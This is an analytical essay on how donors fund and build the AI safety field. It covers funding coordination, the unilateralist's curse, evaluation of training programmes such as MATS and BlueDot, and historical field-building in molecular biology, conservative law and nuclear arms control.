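GiveWell faced a version of this problem in 2015, when Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, was rich enough to meet all the needs of GiveWell's recommended charities. Good Ventures could have waited to see what smaller donors gave and then filled the remaining gaps. GiveWell called this "funging", because it makes one donor's money interchangeable with another's. The charities would have received everything they needed, but smaller donors would have had little reason to give, since their gifts would only have saved Good Ventures money. Good Ventures could instead have matched smaller gifts dollar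 for dollar. That would have encouraged other donors, but it would also have let them determine how much the foundation gave and to whom.

GiveWell chose a compromise it called "splitting", in which Good Ventures committed in advance to a fair share of the funding gap. GiveWell wanted Good Ventures to cover either all of the most important needs, which came to $24.9 million, or half of a longer list worth about $89 million, whichever was greater. It therefore recommended $44.4 million, half of the longer list. GiveWell knowingly left good opportunities to other donors, at the risk that nobody would fund them.

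In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman was troubled that a donor would give guardedly, and no more than its fair share, when it could simply fund what seemed best. The 50 per cent figure for that share was also open to question. *How should large donors coordinate with small donors*, a post on the EA Forum, reproduces an exchange about whether Good Ventures' fair share was really more than 80 per cent, given its size. Holden Karnofsky answered that GiveWell had expected individual giving to grow over time, but to grow less if Good Ventures filled every funding gap.

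Splitting also protects small donors less than it seems to if it happens every year. Suppose a small donor gives an extra dollar, and the charity carries over whatever it still lacks to the next year. Next year's gap is then a dollar smaller, so the large donor gives 50 cents less that year, 25 cents less the year after, and so on, eventually saving the whole dollar. If only half of any change in the gap carries over each year, the large donor eventually saves about 33 cents. Splitting therefore works best for needs that arise only once.

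GiveWell and Good Ventures dropped the 2015 formula in 2016, and Good Ventures now sets a budget that doesn't depend on the size of the charities' funding gaps. But they were still wary of crowding out other donors. Coefficient Giving's *Good Ventures and giving now vs later 2016 update* (2016) repeats that the foundation did not want a reputation for filling every funding gap it found.

A strict 50 per cent rule would do far more damage in work on existential risk, where Coefficient may supply $1 billion of the $1.25 billion that private donors give in 2026. If Coefficient gave no more than everyone else combined, the total would fall to $500 million. To restore it to $1.25 billion, other donors would have to give another $375 million, and Coefficient would have to match that increase.

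SFF has tried matching on a smaller scale. About $9.7 million of its 2025 recommendations were pledges that pay out only if the applicant raises money elsewhere. Applicants choose the matching rate. The Centre for the Governance of AI chose 25 cents per dollar, so it had to raise almost $2.8 million to collect its full $696,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose three dollars per dollar and needed only $90,000 to collect $270,000. The S-process gives more weight to applicants who accept part of their money as a match, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Matching grants for fundraising outside of the S-Process*. The extra weight makes sense if the match attracts new money, but it is a mistake if the match only draws donors away from a similar charity or if they would have given anyway.

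Donors could also agree on a rule before they give. *Funding public projects* (2021) examines one called the Nash product rule. Each donor states how much she values a dollar to each project, and the rule divides their combined money to maximise the product of their benefits. Suppose two donors have $100 each. Each has a favourite project that the other thinks worthless, and both think a third project is 80 per cent as good as their favourite. If they give separately to their favourites, each gets a benefit of 100. The rule puts all $200 into the third project, which gives each a benefit of 160. A weakness is that, unlike the S-process, the rule treats a project's last dollar as no less valuable than its first.

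### What if one donor makes a mistake?

A harmful project can go ahead with only one funder. Suppose ten donors independently consider a project that would do more harm than good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it worthwhile. The chance that all ten turn it down is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so the chance that at least one funds it is about 65 per cent. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. It can arise even when every donor means well and is usually right, because the most optimistic donor determines whether the project is funded.

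Regranting can worsen the unilateralist's curse by adding people who can act alone. If 100 regrantors consider the same harmful project and each has a 1 per cent chance of approving it, the chance that at least one approves it is 63 per cent. This calculation overstates the danger somewhat, because few applicants approach that many funders and a regranting programme may have staff who check for harm.

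The S-process deliberately gives a lot of power to the most enthusiastic recommender, so a grant can go ahead even when others object. In 2025 SFF recommended $667,000 for Ovelle Bio, a biotechnology company, although at least two recommenders wanted to dissociate themselves from the grant publicly. In 2024 it recommended $119,000 for the Charter Cities Institute despite similar objections. SFF marks these grants with an asterisk but doesn't publish the objectors' reasons, so it's unclear whether they thought the grants harmful or merely wasteful.

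Donors could require more than one approval. This would stop more harmful projects, but it would also stop good projects that most people fail to appreciate. The table assumes that each of ten donors has a 10 per cent chance of approving a harmful project and a 30 per cent chance of approving a good but unusual one.

| Approvals needed | Chance that the harmful project gets money | Chance that the unusual project gets money |
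|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 85% |
| 3 | 7% | 62% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 15% |
| 10 | Almost none | Almost none |

Requiring a second approval lowers the harmful project's chances by 39 percentage points and the good one's by only 12. Requiring all ten approvals would give every donor a veto, which would be disastrous for unusual work. It would even stop most conventional projects, since one that each donor has a 90 per cent chance of approving would win all ten approvals only 35 per cent of the time.

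In practice, whoever administers the money may be able to veto grants. Habryka, who helped build the S-process, says in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects* that SFF's small board has been risk-averse and opinionated about which grants it allows. If he is right, an unusual project needs both an enthusiastic recommender and a board willing to allow it.

Sharing information is usually better than a veto, because it can prevent mistakes without taking the decision away from anyone. If the ten donors pool what they know and each becomes only 2 per cent likely to approve the harmful project, the chance that it gets money falls from 65 to 18 per cent. SFF may share applications with other funders, and its *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists what its simulation would have recommended with another $5 million or $15 million. The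 AI evaluation group METR, for example, would have received an extra $220,000 from the smaller sum and $1.21 million from the larger one. Other donors can use the list to find groups that still need money, but the list doesn't explain why the recommenders liked them.

The danger is that donors will copy each other's conclusions. If all ten follow the same adviser, nobody is left to notice what the adviser has missed. The harmful project's chance of getting money falls to 10 per cent, but the good, unusual project's chance also falls, from 97 to 30 per cent.

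Copying also makes it hard to learn from other people's decisions. Suppose a donor likes a project that nine others have rejected, and she began by thinking it equally likely to be harmful or good but unusual. If the nine decided independently, and the chances in the table are right, she should now think it about 76 per cent likely to be harmful. But if eight copied the ninth, there was only one independent rejection, and the figure is 30 per cent. She can't tell which figure applies unless she knows how the others decided.

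Donors should therefore tell each other what they have found out and why they turned a project down, but form their own view before they hear anyone else's. They could require a second donor's approval only for projects that might do serious and irreversible harm, such as research that could make a virus more contagious. A summer school for philosophy students can go ahead with one enthusiastic funder, because if she is wrong, she will mostly have wasted her own money.

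## How are researchers recruited and trained, and does it work?

A large part of the field's money is spent on finding and training people. Coefficient Giving's capacity-building team gave away over $150 million in 2025, and its 11 staff make up a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers (Bergal 2026, *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*). The training programmes it funds are popular, and many reject most applicants. It is much less clear whether they add many people to the field, because hardly anyone has studied what happened to the rejected applicants.

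### How people find the field

Neel Nanda, a senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, told Bergal how he came to work on AI safety. At 14 he read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, which led him to LessWrong and effective altruism. At 17 or 18 he went to ESPR, a summer camp on reasoning. He made friends in the effective altruism group at Cambridge but still expected to go into finance. In a call, 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he could look into AI safety without committing his life to it, and put him in touch with people already doing it. He nearly accepted a job at the trading firm Jane Street in 2020, but instead spent a year on three internships, after which Anthropic hired him. He now thinks one of the internships, at the Future of Humanity Institute, had no useful direct impact.

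Nanda could count as a success for the novel, the camp, the student group and the careers adviser, and perhaps each of them was necessary. But giving all four full credit would count one researcher as four.

Chance played an even larger part in other people's stories. Someone handed Marius Hobbhahn a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015, and eight years later he founded Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, thinks he got his job partly because of a conversation in a hot tub at a student retreat. Bergal admits that she picked these stories, so we can't infer from them how common such paths are.

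She does have broader evidence. In 2020 and 2023 her team surveyed a few hundred people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. One question asked them to name, without prompting, the four most important influences on their careers. In 2023, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. These are some of the answers:

| Influence | Respondents naming it (of 329) | Share |
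|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| MATS | 6 | 2% |
| Online AI safety course, later run by BlueDot | 5 | 2% |

MATS and the online course rank low mainly because they were new. The answers mostly reflect 2020 to 2022, and Bergal warns against treating them as current. She thinks more people now come to AI safety without first going through effective altruism. She also says her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations. She adds that respondents may have thought of projects Open Philanthropy funded because it was the one asking.

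I don't expect any of these corrections to reduce the influence of student groups to zero, since a quarter of respondents mentioned them unprompted. But the survey has the same gap as MIRI's question to its new helpers, because it mostly reached people who had already joined the field or were on their way, and missed the students who went to the same meetings but chose other careers.

### Four programmes

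After first contact, recruits often take an introductory course, then look for technical training or a fellowship, and then apply for jobs. Few take every step, and many get stuck after the first.

BlueDot Impact teaches beginners, who read set texts and discuss them online in small groups with a facilitator, usually alongside a job or a degree. Its early course on AI alignment had 342 participants in 2022. Courses like this are cheap to expand because they need no laboratory or housing, and facilitators don't have to be leading researchers. BlueDot has raised $35 million in all.

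ARENA teaches people who can already program how to build and train neural networks and examine what happens inside them. Each group of about 30 spends roughly five weeks in London and pays no fees. ARENA also puts its teaching materials online for anyone to use.

MATS pairs newcomers with established researchers for about three months, and some scholars stay on for several more. In the winter of 2023–24, it had 63 scholars and 20 mentors. MATS reports that it paid scholars $30 an hour, after cutting the rate from $40 on the advice of former scholars. At $30 an hour, ten 40-hour weeks would come to $12,000 per scholar, before housing, computing and staff. By 2026, a round had about 120 fellows and 100 mentors.

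The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security runs a different kind of programme, the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship. It takes about 30 people a year, most of whom already work in government, science, medicine or industry and keep their jobs during the fellowship. They meet at a few workshops over the year to learn from senior officials and each other, and the centre pays for their travel. The fellowship builds capacity by connecting people who might have to manage an epidemic together. A placement rate would not show whether it works, because the fellows already had jobs when they joined.

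MATS is by far the best documented of the four, and it has become much harder to get into. It accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025, or about 7 per cent of those who finished every stage of the application. Ryan Kidd, its director, gave these figures in *the bar at MATS has raised every program for 4 years now*.

Rejected applicants pay part of the cost of this. yeedrag (2025), in *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, logged 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, 13 of them on questions set by particular mentors. About 600 people reached the last stage in summer 2026. If each had spent 22 hours, they would have spent 13,200 hours between them, about seven years of full-time work, to fill 120 places. (The hours aren't all wasted, since yeedrag could reuse many of the answers for other fellowships.)

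### How well can programmes pick people?

MATS (2026), an unsigned analysis of the program's admissions data, suggests that selection becomes quite inaccurate near the top of the applicant pool. The analysis seems to be machine-written, so its details may be unreliable. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. A language model screened the applications and scored those that passed, and research mentors chose from the top 600 or so.

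Applicants also took a programming test, which predicted fairly well who got in. A randomly chosen successful applicant would have outscored a randomly chosen unsuccessful one 70 to 78 per cent of the time. But in three rounds the scores had almost no correlation with mentors' later ratings of the people they had taught. In three earlier rounds, everything in the application together explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in those ratings.

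The analysis recommends dropping the programming test or giving it less weight, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks because mentors rate only the people who got in, most of whom scored well. A test can be excellent at weeding out people who can't program and still be useless for ranking the rest, just as height hardly predicts success among professional basketball players. The data do support the narrower conclusion that the last person admitted and the first person rejected are probably about equally promising.

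### Why placement rates mislead

Programmes often advertise the share of their graduates who now work in the field. LASR Labs, a London research programme, gives 90 per cent, and Talos, a European policy fellowship, gives 70 per cent (58 of 83 alumni). BlueDot says that 25 per cent of its graduates "land impactful roles within six months", but doesn't define an impactful role or say how many graduates it asked. All three figures appear in Thomas-Walters (2026), *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, an audit of 17 programmes. MATS found that 61 per cent of participants in its spring 2024 extension were working full-time on AI safety within five months. Only some scholars go on to an extension, so this group was probably more committed than the average scholar.

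Even an accurate placement rate doesn't measure counterfactual impact, because some graduates would have entered the field anyway. A hypothetical programme with 100 places at $30,000 each costs $3 million. If 80 graduates later work in the field, the cost appears to be $37,500 per worker. But if only 20 of those 80 would have done something else without the programme, it has added 20 workers at $150,000 each.

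The programme may also have helped its graduates get jobs that someone equally good would otherwise have taken. The last column is based on the assumption that this is true of half the jobs.

| Graduates in the field who would not otherwise be there | Workers added per 100 places | Cost of each | Cost if half the jobs would have been filled equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 80 | $37,500 | $75,000 |
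| Half | 40 | $75,000 | $150,000 |
| A quarter | 20 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| A tenth | 8 | $375,000 | $750,000 |

The placement rate is 80 per cent in every row, while the cost varies twentyfold. A programme can also raise its placement rate while becoming less useful. If it admitted only people who were already likely to find work in the field, it might place 90 per cent of them but add only 9 workers per 100 places, because only a tenth needed the help. A programme that took a chance on outsiders might place 40 per cent and add 20 workers.

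Estimates of the value of training are very sensitive to the assumed cost of each new researcher. In an EA Forum comment, Holton assumed that a new researcher costs $30,000 and does the equivalent of ten good years of research, which gives 333 research years per $1 million. If each researcher cost $150,000, $1 million would give only 67 research years.

Of the 342 participants in BlueDot's 2022 alignment course, 18 worked on AI safety when they started, and 123 (36 per cent) did by early 2024. But 85 of the 105 newcomers had said when they applied that they wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had not, and BlueDot's staff judged that most of them would not have entered it without the course. If we count only those 20 as additional, the course added about 6 workers per 100 participants.

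That is probably too harsh, since some of the 85 might have given up without help. It could also be too generous, because ChatGPT came out in November 2022, after many of these people had taken the course, and a lot of people then became interested in AI safety for the first time.

MATS reports that when it asked its scholars in winter 2023–24 what they would have done without the programme, 24 per cent said they might have done alignment research on their own without a mentor, 13 per cent said they might have done it with one, and 21 per cent said they might have worked for a technology company on something else. They could give more than one answer. In another survey, 30 per cent of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters regards the 30 per cent figure as possibly the most important finding in MATS's report, because people that keen were likely to enter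 the field anyway, so MATS may be mistaking good selection for an effect of the programme. I think this is only partly right, because many people who are keen enough to work unpaid never find anyone to teach them research.

### Is getting there sooner worth anything?

Kidd answered the audit in the discussion beneath it. He says MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants and mainly tries to get them into AI safety careers as fast as possible. Many would have got there eventually. In the alumni survey, 10 per cent said MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14 per cent by one to six months. He also cites the 78 per cent who said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS, but the figure isn't much use unless we know how many chose "possibly".

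His argument is better than it may sound, and it gets stronger as timelines get shorter. In the illustrative programme, each place produces 0.2 workers who would not otherwise have entered the field and 0.6 who would have entered anyway. If the programme gets the second group started six months early, and careers last ten years before AI changes everything, each place adds 2 years of work from the first group and 0.3 years from the second. Speed then contributes 13 per cent of the total. If only three useful years remain, it contributes 0.3 of 0.9 years, or a third.

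Programmes can also save employers the work of searching for staff. A fellowship lets an organisation watch someone work for three months before it offers a job. One reader of the audit pointed out that part of what looks like mere selection from the participant's side is therefore a service to the employer, and Thomas-Walters agreed. Employers could estimate what they would have spent to find the same person, but nobody seems to have asked them.

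Of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, 139 had done at least one other fellowship. Donors who add up the placements reported by every programme will therefore count some people two or three times.

### Would the rejected applicants have done as well?

None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published any comparison group. Only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims, one gave the full cost of each outcome, and none had set its measure of success before a cohort started. The auditor, Thomas-Walters, is a professional evaluator who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. She used AI to find the figures and checked them against the programmes' own pages. She estimates that at least $70 million has gone into such programmes.

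AI Safety Camp, which runs on $60,000 to $300,000 a year, was the only programme to commission an outside assessment and publish it in full. The assessor noted that the camp draws on people already interested in AI safety, so participants who appear to have progressed a lot may not have needed the camp to do so. Kidd suspects that the camp paid for the study because it was struggling to raise money, and that richer programmes had no such incentive. He is probably right, but that hardly excuses the richer programmes or donors who don't insist on evidence.

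Kidd also says that Coefficient has investigated MATS in detail several times without publishing the results. These investigations can help Coefficient choose its grants, but other donors and students choosing between programmes can't use them, and nobody outside can check them for mistakes.

Most programmes score their applicants, so they could estimate their own effect by comparing people just above the admission line with those just below it. If the two groups started out about equally good, later differences would come mostly from the programme. Economists call a refined version of this a regression discontinuity design. Thomas-Walters proposes checking who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. This is often visible on LinkedIn, so the study wouldn't depend on survey responses. The programmes would need consent or another lawful basis to use old applications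 this way.

No AI safety programme in the audit has published such a comparison, but researchers elsewhere have. Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt studied young scientists in the Netherlands who narrowly won or narrowly missed an early grant. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much research funding as the narrow losers. Winning a prize makes people look better as well as helping them do better work, and the method doesn't show how much each effect contributed to the gap.

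The same would be true of a fellowship. In a 2025 survey of its alumni, MATS had 123 responses. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 people named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. If the main benefit is a better CV, some fellows are simply overtaking other applicants for the same jobs. (The respondents chose to take part, so the unhappy alumni are probably missing.)

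The main practical difficulty is that cohorts are small. If 70 per cent of those admitted and 50 per cent of those rejected ended up in the field, a simple comparison would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. If the figures were 70 and 60 per cent, it would need about 350 in each. In summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers and put 63 people on a waiting list, so one round might be just large enough to detect the larger difference, but only if the comparison included fellows well above the admission cutoff. ARENA, with 30 participants, is too small to detect either difference alone. Several programmes would have to pool their data.

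Another objection is that a comparison of applicants near the admission line leaves out the strongest participants. A staff member at ML4Good, which runs introductory AI safety courses, thinks the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other 12 together. Thomas-Walters replied that the best applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the programme may make the most difference to those near the line.

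Hobbhahn's case complicates her reply. He was already doing some AI safety research when he joined MATS, and he would very likely have counted as a success under her measure whether or not he got in. But he says Apollo would not exist without MATS, where he developed his research plan and met his first colleagues. This is only his own account. If he is right, MATS's biggest effect was on what an excellent researcher did next, and a study that measured only whether people worked in the field would have missed it.

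A lottery among the best applicants would solve some of these problems by giving the strongest people a comparison group too. One commenter suggested that MATS try it for a single round. Kidd thinks AI may leave the field only a few years, and he doesn't want to waste any of them on weaker groups of fellows. He also says mentors are MATS's main clients. They volunteer their time, choose their own fellows, and might leave if MATS assigned them fellows at random. These are fair objections to a lottery, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to last year's rejected applicants.

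Anyone who runs such a comparison should publish the plan first. Otherwise a programme could run it privately and release only a flattering result. ML4Good has promised to try a comparison group with its next intake, and the audit prompted it to publish an impact assessment it had shown only to a funder.

### Is the field short of researchers?

The value of another trained researcher also depends on whether anyone can employ her. The usual estimate is that about 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, roughly 600 on technical research and 500 on policy, governance and advocacy. It comes from a list of organisations, with staff numbers guessed from team pages, LinkedIn and published work. Part-time workers count as fractions.

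This number is rough. The first version listed one organisation twice and counted 25 people at a Cambridge centre where a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of the work was relevant. But it put only 15 technical safety staff at OpenAI and 40 at Anthropic, and it missed academics who do relevant work without calling it AI safety. The same compiler had estimated 400 for 2022, but part of the growth since then may come from a longer list. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) guessed that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but nobody had published a reliable update by spring 2026.

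Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows would graduate from research programmes in 2026. Some will already have jobs and others will do a second fellowship. But even if the field has grown quickly since it was counted at roughly 1,100 people, it can't absorb 2,000 beginners a year for long.

Employers say they lack experienced people. MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders in late 2025 and concluded that the bottleneck is senior researchers who can supervise others. Each can supervise only a few juniors well. Organisations therefore hire people who need little supervision, and rely heavily on references from researchers they trust. In BlueDot Impact's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, managers similarly asked for people who could lead work independently and cared deeply about AI risk.

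I would discount this a little, because employers in every industry would like staff who arrive fully trained and can easily say so in an interview. Kidd likewise says that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, yet MATS expected to accept only 27 per cent of the mentors who applied for winter 2026. Apparently plenty of people are willing to mentor, but too few meet MATS's standard. The shortage still seems real, and it makes placement rates even less informative. If supervisors' time is the limit, a graduate who joins a research team may be taking up time that another beginner would have had.

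### Too many researchers and too few founders?

Chris Clay argues in *AI safety's talent pipeline is over-optimised for researchers* that most programmes select and produce researchers, although research isn't the most neglected talent. This leaves fewer people to do advocacy or run organisations, so those jobs tend to go to former researchers, who may not be especially good at them.

Two years earlier, MATS had published *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* (2024), which drew on 31 interviews and sorted the field's workers into three types: connectors, who create new lines of research; iterators, who run experiments on existing ones; and amplifiers, who manage and communicate. The large AI companies mostly wanted experienced iterators. Organisations with 10 to 30 staff wanted amplifiers most, which makes sense, because at about that size a founder can no longer manage everyone herself.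 Kidd told the podcast Into AI Safety that training amplifiers was the easiest improvement the field could make, though by his own account MATS mostly trains iterators.

Bergal goes further. She thinks many people now joining the larger safety organisations would do more good by founding new capacity-building organisations or being among their first employees. Others blame the field's culture, in which researchers get more respect than founders and often more pay, so an ambitious person has little reason to risk starting something.

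Research programmes do produce founders, as Apollo shows, and MATS reports that about a tenth of its earlier alumni have started an AI safety organisation. Founders also need to know which research is worth doing, and working as a researcher is one of the better ways to find out. The field may also lack good ideas more than founders, in which case new organisations would mostly compete for the same staff. Advocates of founders answer that plenty of promising lines of research could use more people.

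The evidence that founders are scarce is weak. It is mostly anecdotal, and no incubator (an organisation that helps people start new ones) seems to have reported that it can't find promising applicants. Bergal and Kidd both know the field extremely well, but she funds new capacity-building organisations and he runs one, which may bias their views. The evidence that managers are scarce is stronger, because growing organisations told MATS that they wanted them.

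Recruiting from other professions is the obvious way to get experienced people quickly, but the field is bad at it. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people with an average of 15 years' experience in areas such as law, policy and technology. They called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Research fellowships suit a 23-year-old who can move to Berkeley for three months much better than a 45-year-old with children and a mortgage. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* suggests that organisers should seek out talented people rather than wait for applications. Its model is Praxis, an event that introduced champion debaters to AI safety and had no application process.

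Better data would help settle the argument. Thomas-Walters suggests finding out how long vacancies stay open, how often employers have to readvertise them, how many people apply for each kind of job, and why searches fail. If junior research posts fill in a week while operations posts stay empty for six months, donors should pay for a different kind of training.

Managers told MATS that experienced engineers get much more out of AI tools than beginners do, because beginners tend to accept bad code that someone else then has to rewrite. They expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years. But today's juniors would be the senior researchers of five years' time, so an organisation that stops hiring them will depend on others to train them.

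## What happened when donors built other fields?

Luke Muehlhauser, who had directed MIRI until 2015, studied some earlier research fields that private donors had helped build. He did this for Open Philanthropy, which wanted lessons for the young field of AI safety. In *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (2017), he concluded that donors had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as workshops, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. The details of the cases are less encouraging.

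### Molecular biology

Between 1913 and 1933 the Rockefeller philanthropies spent $45 million on the natural and medical sciences, nearly all of it on buildings and endowments and most of it at a few large institutions. Kohler explains in *The Management of Science* (1976) that their officers avoided choosing research projects because they didn't want to be accused of dictating to scientists. By the mid-1920s, universities had grown so much that the Rockefeller Foundation could no longer influence all of academic science by funding institutions.

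Warren Weaver, a mathematician, took charge of the Rockefeller Foundation's natural sciences division in 1932. His programme, which ran from 1933 to 1951 according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, applied the tools of physics and chemistry to living things. A typical grant paid a scientist or small group about $6,700 a year for three years for a particular project, and Weaver had chosen 39 projects by the end of 1934. The programme's focus was largely a response to the shortage of money during the Depression. Weaver had first hoped to support earth science too, and to rely on grants that universities could spend as they liked.

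Weaver, one of the most famous field-builders in the history of philanthropy, decided against building up biophysics, although it was close to his interests. It had no recognised departments in 1938, and he noticed that able young physicists were reluctant to enter a field with so few permanent jobs. To change this, the foundation would have had to endow chairs, build laboratories and recruit systematically, which it was unwilling to do. Weaver preferred biochemistry and genetics, which already had jobs and students.

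Weaver's grantees included Linus Pauling, who worked on chemical bonds, and George Beadle and Edward Tatum, who showed how genes govern metabolism. By the 1950s government and industry were paying for such work on a larger scale, and the foundation moved on to agriculture, as Weaver had urged. European governments took up the field around 1960 and founded their own institutes, according to *Internationalism and the History of Molecular Biology* (Rheinberger, 2012).

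Accounts differ on how much credit the foundation deserves. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller Foundation Establishes Molecular Biology* claims that it rooted the new science "almost singlehandedly", but the Roundtable is an association of donors. The historian Pnina Abir-Am argued in 1982 that the foundation sped up the use of physical methods in biology but did not directly create the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (García Deister, 2011) recounts that four other historians each published a reply. Kohler thinks Weaver changed biochemistry a good deal, but notes that Weaver's central idea was familiar to biologists.

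Part of the dispute is about what "molecular biology" means. When Weaver introduced the term in 1938, he meant almost any study of life's smallest structures with modern instruments. By the 1950s it meant a narrower science of genes and proteins, built largely around the structure of DNA, according to Olby's *The Molecular Revolution in Biology* (1990). The foundation has a strong claim to have advanced the broad field Weaver described, but a weaker claim to have founded the narrower one.

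The foundation also didn't get everything it had hoped for. In 1934 Weaver asked his trustees whether genetics might one day let people breed "superior men", and whether science could make human behaviour rational. *Biopower*, a chapter on the field's history, describes the programme's aim as social control. Most of us will be glad that the programme produced better biochemistry instead.

### The conservative legal movement

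By the 1960s left-leaning lawyers dominated American law schools and public-interest law, partly thanks to grants from the Ford Foundation. Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008) describes how conservatives responded. Muehlhauser relies on this book, which he thought might be the most impressive of the more than 50 histories he read or skimmed. However, he planned to spend less than ten hours on the whole subject.

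The conservatives' early success was law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to analyse legal rules. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly with money that the economist Friedrich Hayek had arranged. Henry Manne, a law professor and fundraiser, then set up seminars that taught economics to law professors and judges. By 1990, 40 per cent of federal judges had attended one. In the 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation began paying for programmes at the leading law schools, and once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools wanted them too. Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to the field between 1985 and 1989.

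It helped that the subject was full of easy discoveries. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he got tenure for pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. A donor who funds the same seminars and fellowships in a harder subject shouldn't expect results so quickly.

Conservative public-interest law firms did much worse at first. They were organised by region and depended on local businessmen, who tended to drop their free-market principles when government intervention would help their own companies. In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticised almost everything the movement was doing in law. He wanted it to rely less on business, compete in the universities, and stop chasing results that were easy to count but achieved little. He persuaded many donors, who had moved their money by the 1990s. Some of it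 went to the Federalist Society, a network founded by conservative law students, and some to new law firms that later won important Supreme Court cases.

Teles calls the report a major turning point. But the new firms also faced friendlier judges, because Republican presidents appointed every new Supreme Court justice between 1969 and 1992.

The Olin Foundation deliberately spent all its money and closed in 2005, but the movement survived. By then, 16 of the 33 students on Manne's Olin fellowships had found academic posts, mostly in law schools. Not everyone the donors trained shared their politics. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who became one of the Supreme Court's leading liberals, was among the judges who attended Manne's seminars.

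### Nuclear arms control

Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb began campaigning to control it in 1945, before any large foundation took an interest. From 1957 the Pugwash conferences brought Western and Soviet scientists together, at first with money from the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. (Coefficient Giving's *History of Philanthropy* lists a study of Pugwash.) In the 1970s the Ford Foundation helped establish university centres for research on arms control, and in the 1980s the Carnegie Corporation made preventing nuclear war one of its main programmes.

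The MacArthur Foundation joined them in 1984, according to Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*. Over the next three decades it made more than 1,700 peace and security grants totaling over $443 million, according to its *Nuclear Challenges*.

The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has fewer than 13,500 in MacArthur's more recent count. Donors can't take much credit for this, because most of the fall followed the end of the Cold War. They have a better claim to some credit for the Nunn–Lugar programme of 1991, through which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. Carnegie and MacArthur had supported some of the work behind it, so some people already had a plan when the Soviet Union collapsed.

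In 2015 MacArthur adopted a more ambitious goal of ending the production of material that could be used in nuclear weapons and eliminating the stockpiles. The foundation reports making 228 grants, worth $100.8 million, as part of this "big bet". Political conditions soon became less favorable, and in 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. At the end of 2020 the foundation decided to leave the field. MacArthur Foundation's *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity* explains that its staff could no longer see how the strategy would reach its goals in time.

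That was a good reason to drop the strategy but a weaker reason to stop all nuclear grants, most of which had been made for other purposes. Inside Philanthropy notes in *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding* that the big bets were always meant to end. By making its older programme part of a bet with an end date, MacArthur had made the field's basic funding depend on an unusually difficult goal.

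The MacArthur Foundation left the nuclear field carefully. According to its *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis*, it spent a final $30 million on 52 grants and used some of the money to support core organisations while they looked for other funders. This was much easier on grantees than the sudden collapse of the FTX Future Fund. But MacArthur also paid to bring new people into the field just as it was about to stop funding it.

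Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected MacArthur's departure to leave a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even allowing for new funders such as Longview. That is less than a third of the roughly $17 million a year that MacArthur had spent on its big bet. Even if Toma's forecast of the total was right, the new money may not have gone to the organisations that lost MacArthur's funding.

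### Molecular nanotechnology

In the mid-1980s the engineer Eric Drexler began to promote molecular nanotechnology, a proposed way of building almost anything with tiny machines that place atoms one by one. A few enthusiasts and donors have kept the idea alive, but it has never attracted much money or scientific attention. The American government used the word "nanotechnology" for a large research programme, but the money went mostly to chemistry and materials science, and Drexler was largely excluded.

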